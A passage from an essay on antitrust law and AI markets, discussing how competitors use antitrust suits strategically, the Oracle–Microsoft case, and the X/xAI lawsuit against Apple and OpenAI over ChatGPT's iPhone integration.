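Secrecy makes the problem worse. A separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June, sets out how the federal government reviews frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Companies already in the process can learn what the reviewers want by taking part, but a start-up cannot prepare for a review without that information.

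### When competitors use antitrust as a weapon

William Baumol and Janusz Ordover argued in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985) that companies also use antitrust law to seek protection from competition. Triple damages make lawsuits attractive, and vague legal standards make their results hard to predict. A case that costs $10 million to bring and has a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 million has an expected payoff of $50 million, five times its cost. A successful company may then compete less fiercely to avoid being sued, which leaves its customers worse off.

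A competitor's complaint about a merger can even be a sign that customers will benefit. In the earlier example of two incumbents and a start-up, each company has a cost of 40 and earns 225 at a price of 55. If two of them merge without cutting costs, the price rises to 60 and the third company's profit rises to 400, so it should welcome the merger. If the merger cuts the merged company's cost to 10, the price falls to 50 and the third company earns only 100. The third company therefore has a reason to sue only when the merger would help customers.

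This reasoning does not apply when a company shuts out its competitors. If it signs every distributor to an exclusive contract, its competitors and customers both lose, and the competitors are often the first to notice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes how Oracle ran its own investigation of Microsoft during the antitrust case of the 1990s, and how Microsoft responded by building a large lobbying operation in Washington. Oracle stood to gain, but the courts found that Microsoft had broken the law, so Oracle's motive was a poor guide to the merits of the case.

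The think tank concludes that repealing antitrust law would reduce rent-seeking, and says competitors bring roughly 95 per cent of antitrust lawsuits. It seems to be counting all private plaintiffs as competitors, but some are customers, such as the four AI subscribers. Repeal would also let companies exclude rivals without legal risk.

The clearest AI example is the lawsuit Elon Musk's companies X and xAI filed against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone, which gave OpenAI users and data that rivals could not get. They also alleged that Apple favoured ChatGPT over xAI's Grok in its App Store. Apple replied that its agreement with OpenAI was not exclusive and that its store treated apps fairly. OpenAI called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later became its competitor.

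Both accounts have some support. A contract that gives one company access to hundreds of millions of phones could work like Google's payments for default search, and the judge refused to dismiss the case that autumn. But the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's download chart in January 2025, after ChatGPT had come to the iPhone, and a year later Apple announced that it would use Google's Gemini models for Siri. OpenAI evidently had not shut its rivals out of the iPhone, although neither event helped Grok.

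Musk's readiness to sue is also inconclusive. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. A sham lawsuit can itself violate American antitrust law, but courts treat a lawsuit as a sham only if no reasonable plaintiff could expect to win it. A company can therefore bring a weak but arguable case mainly to burden a competitor, which usually has to pay its own lawyers even if it wins.
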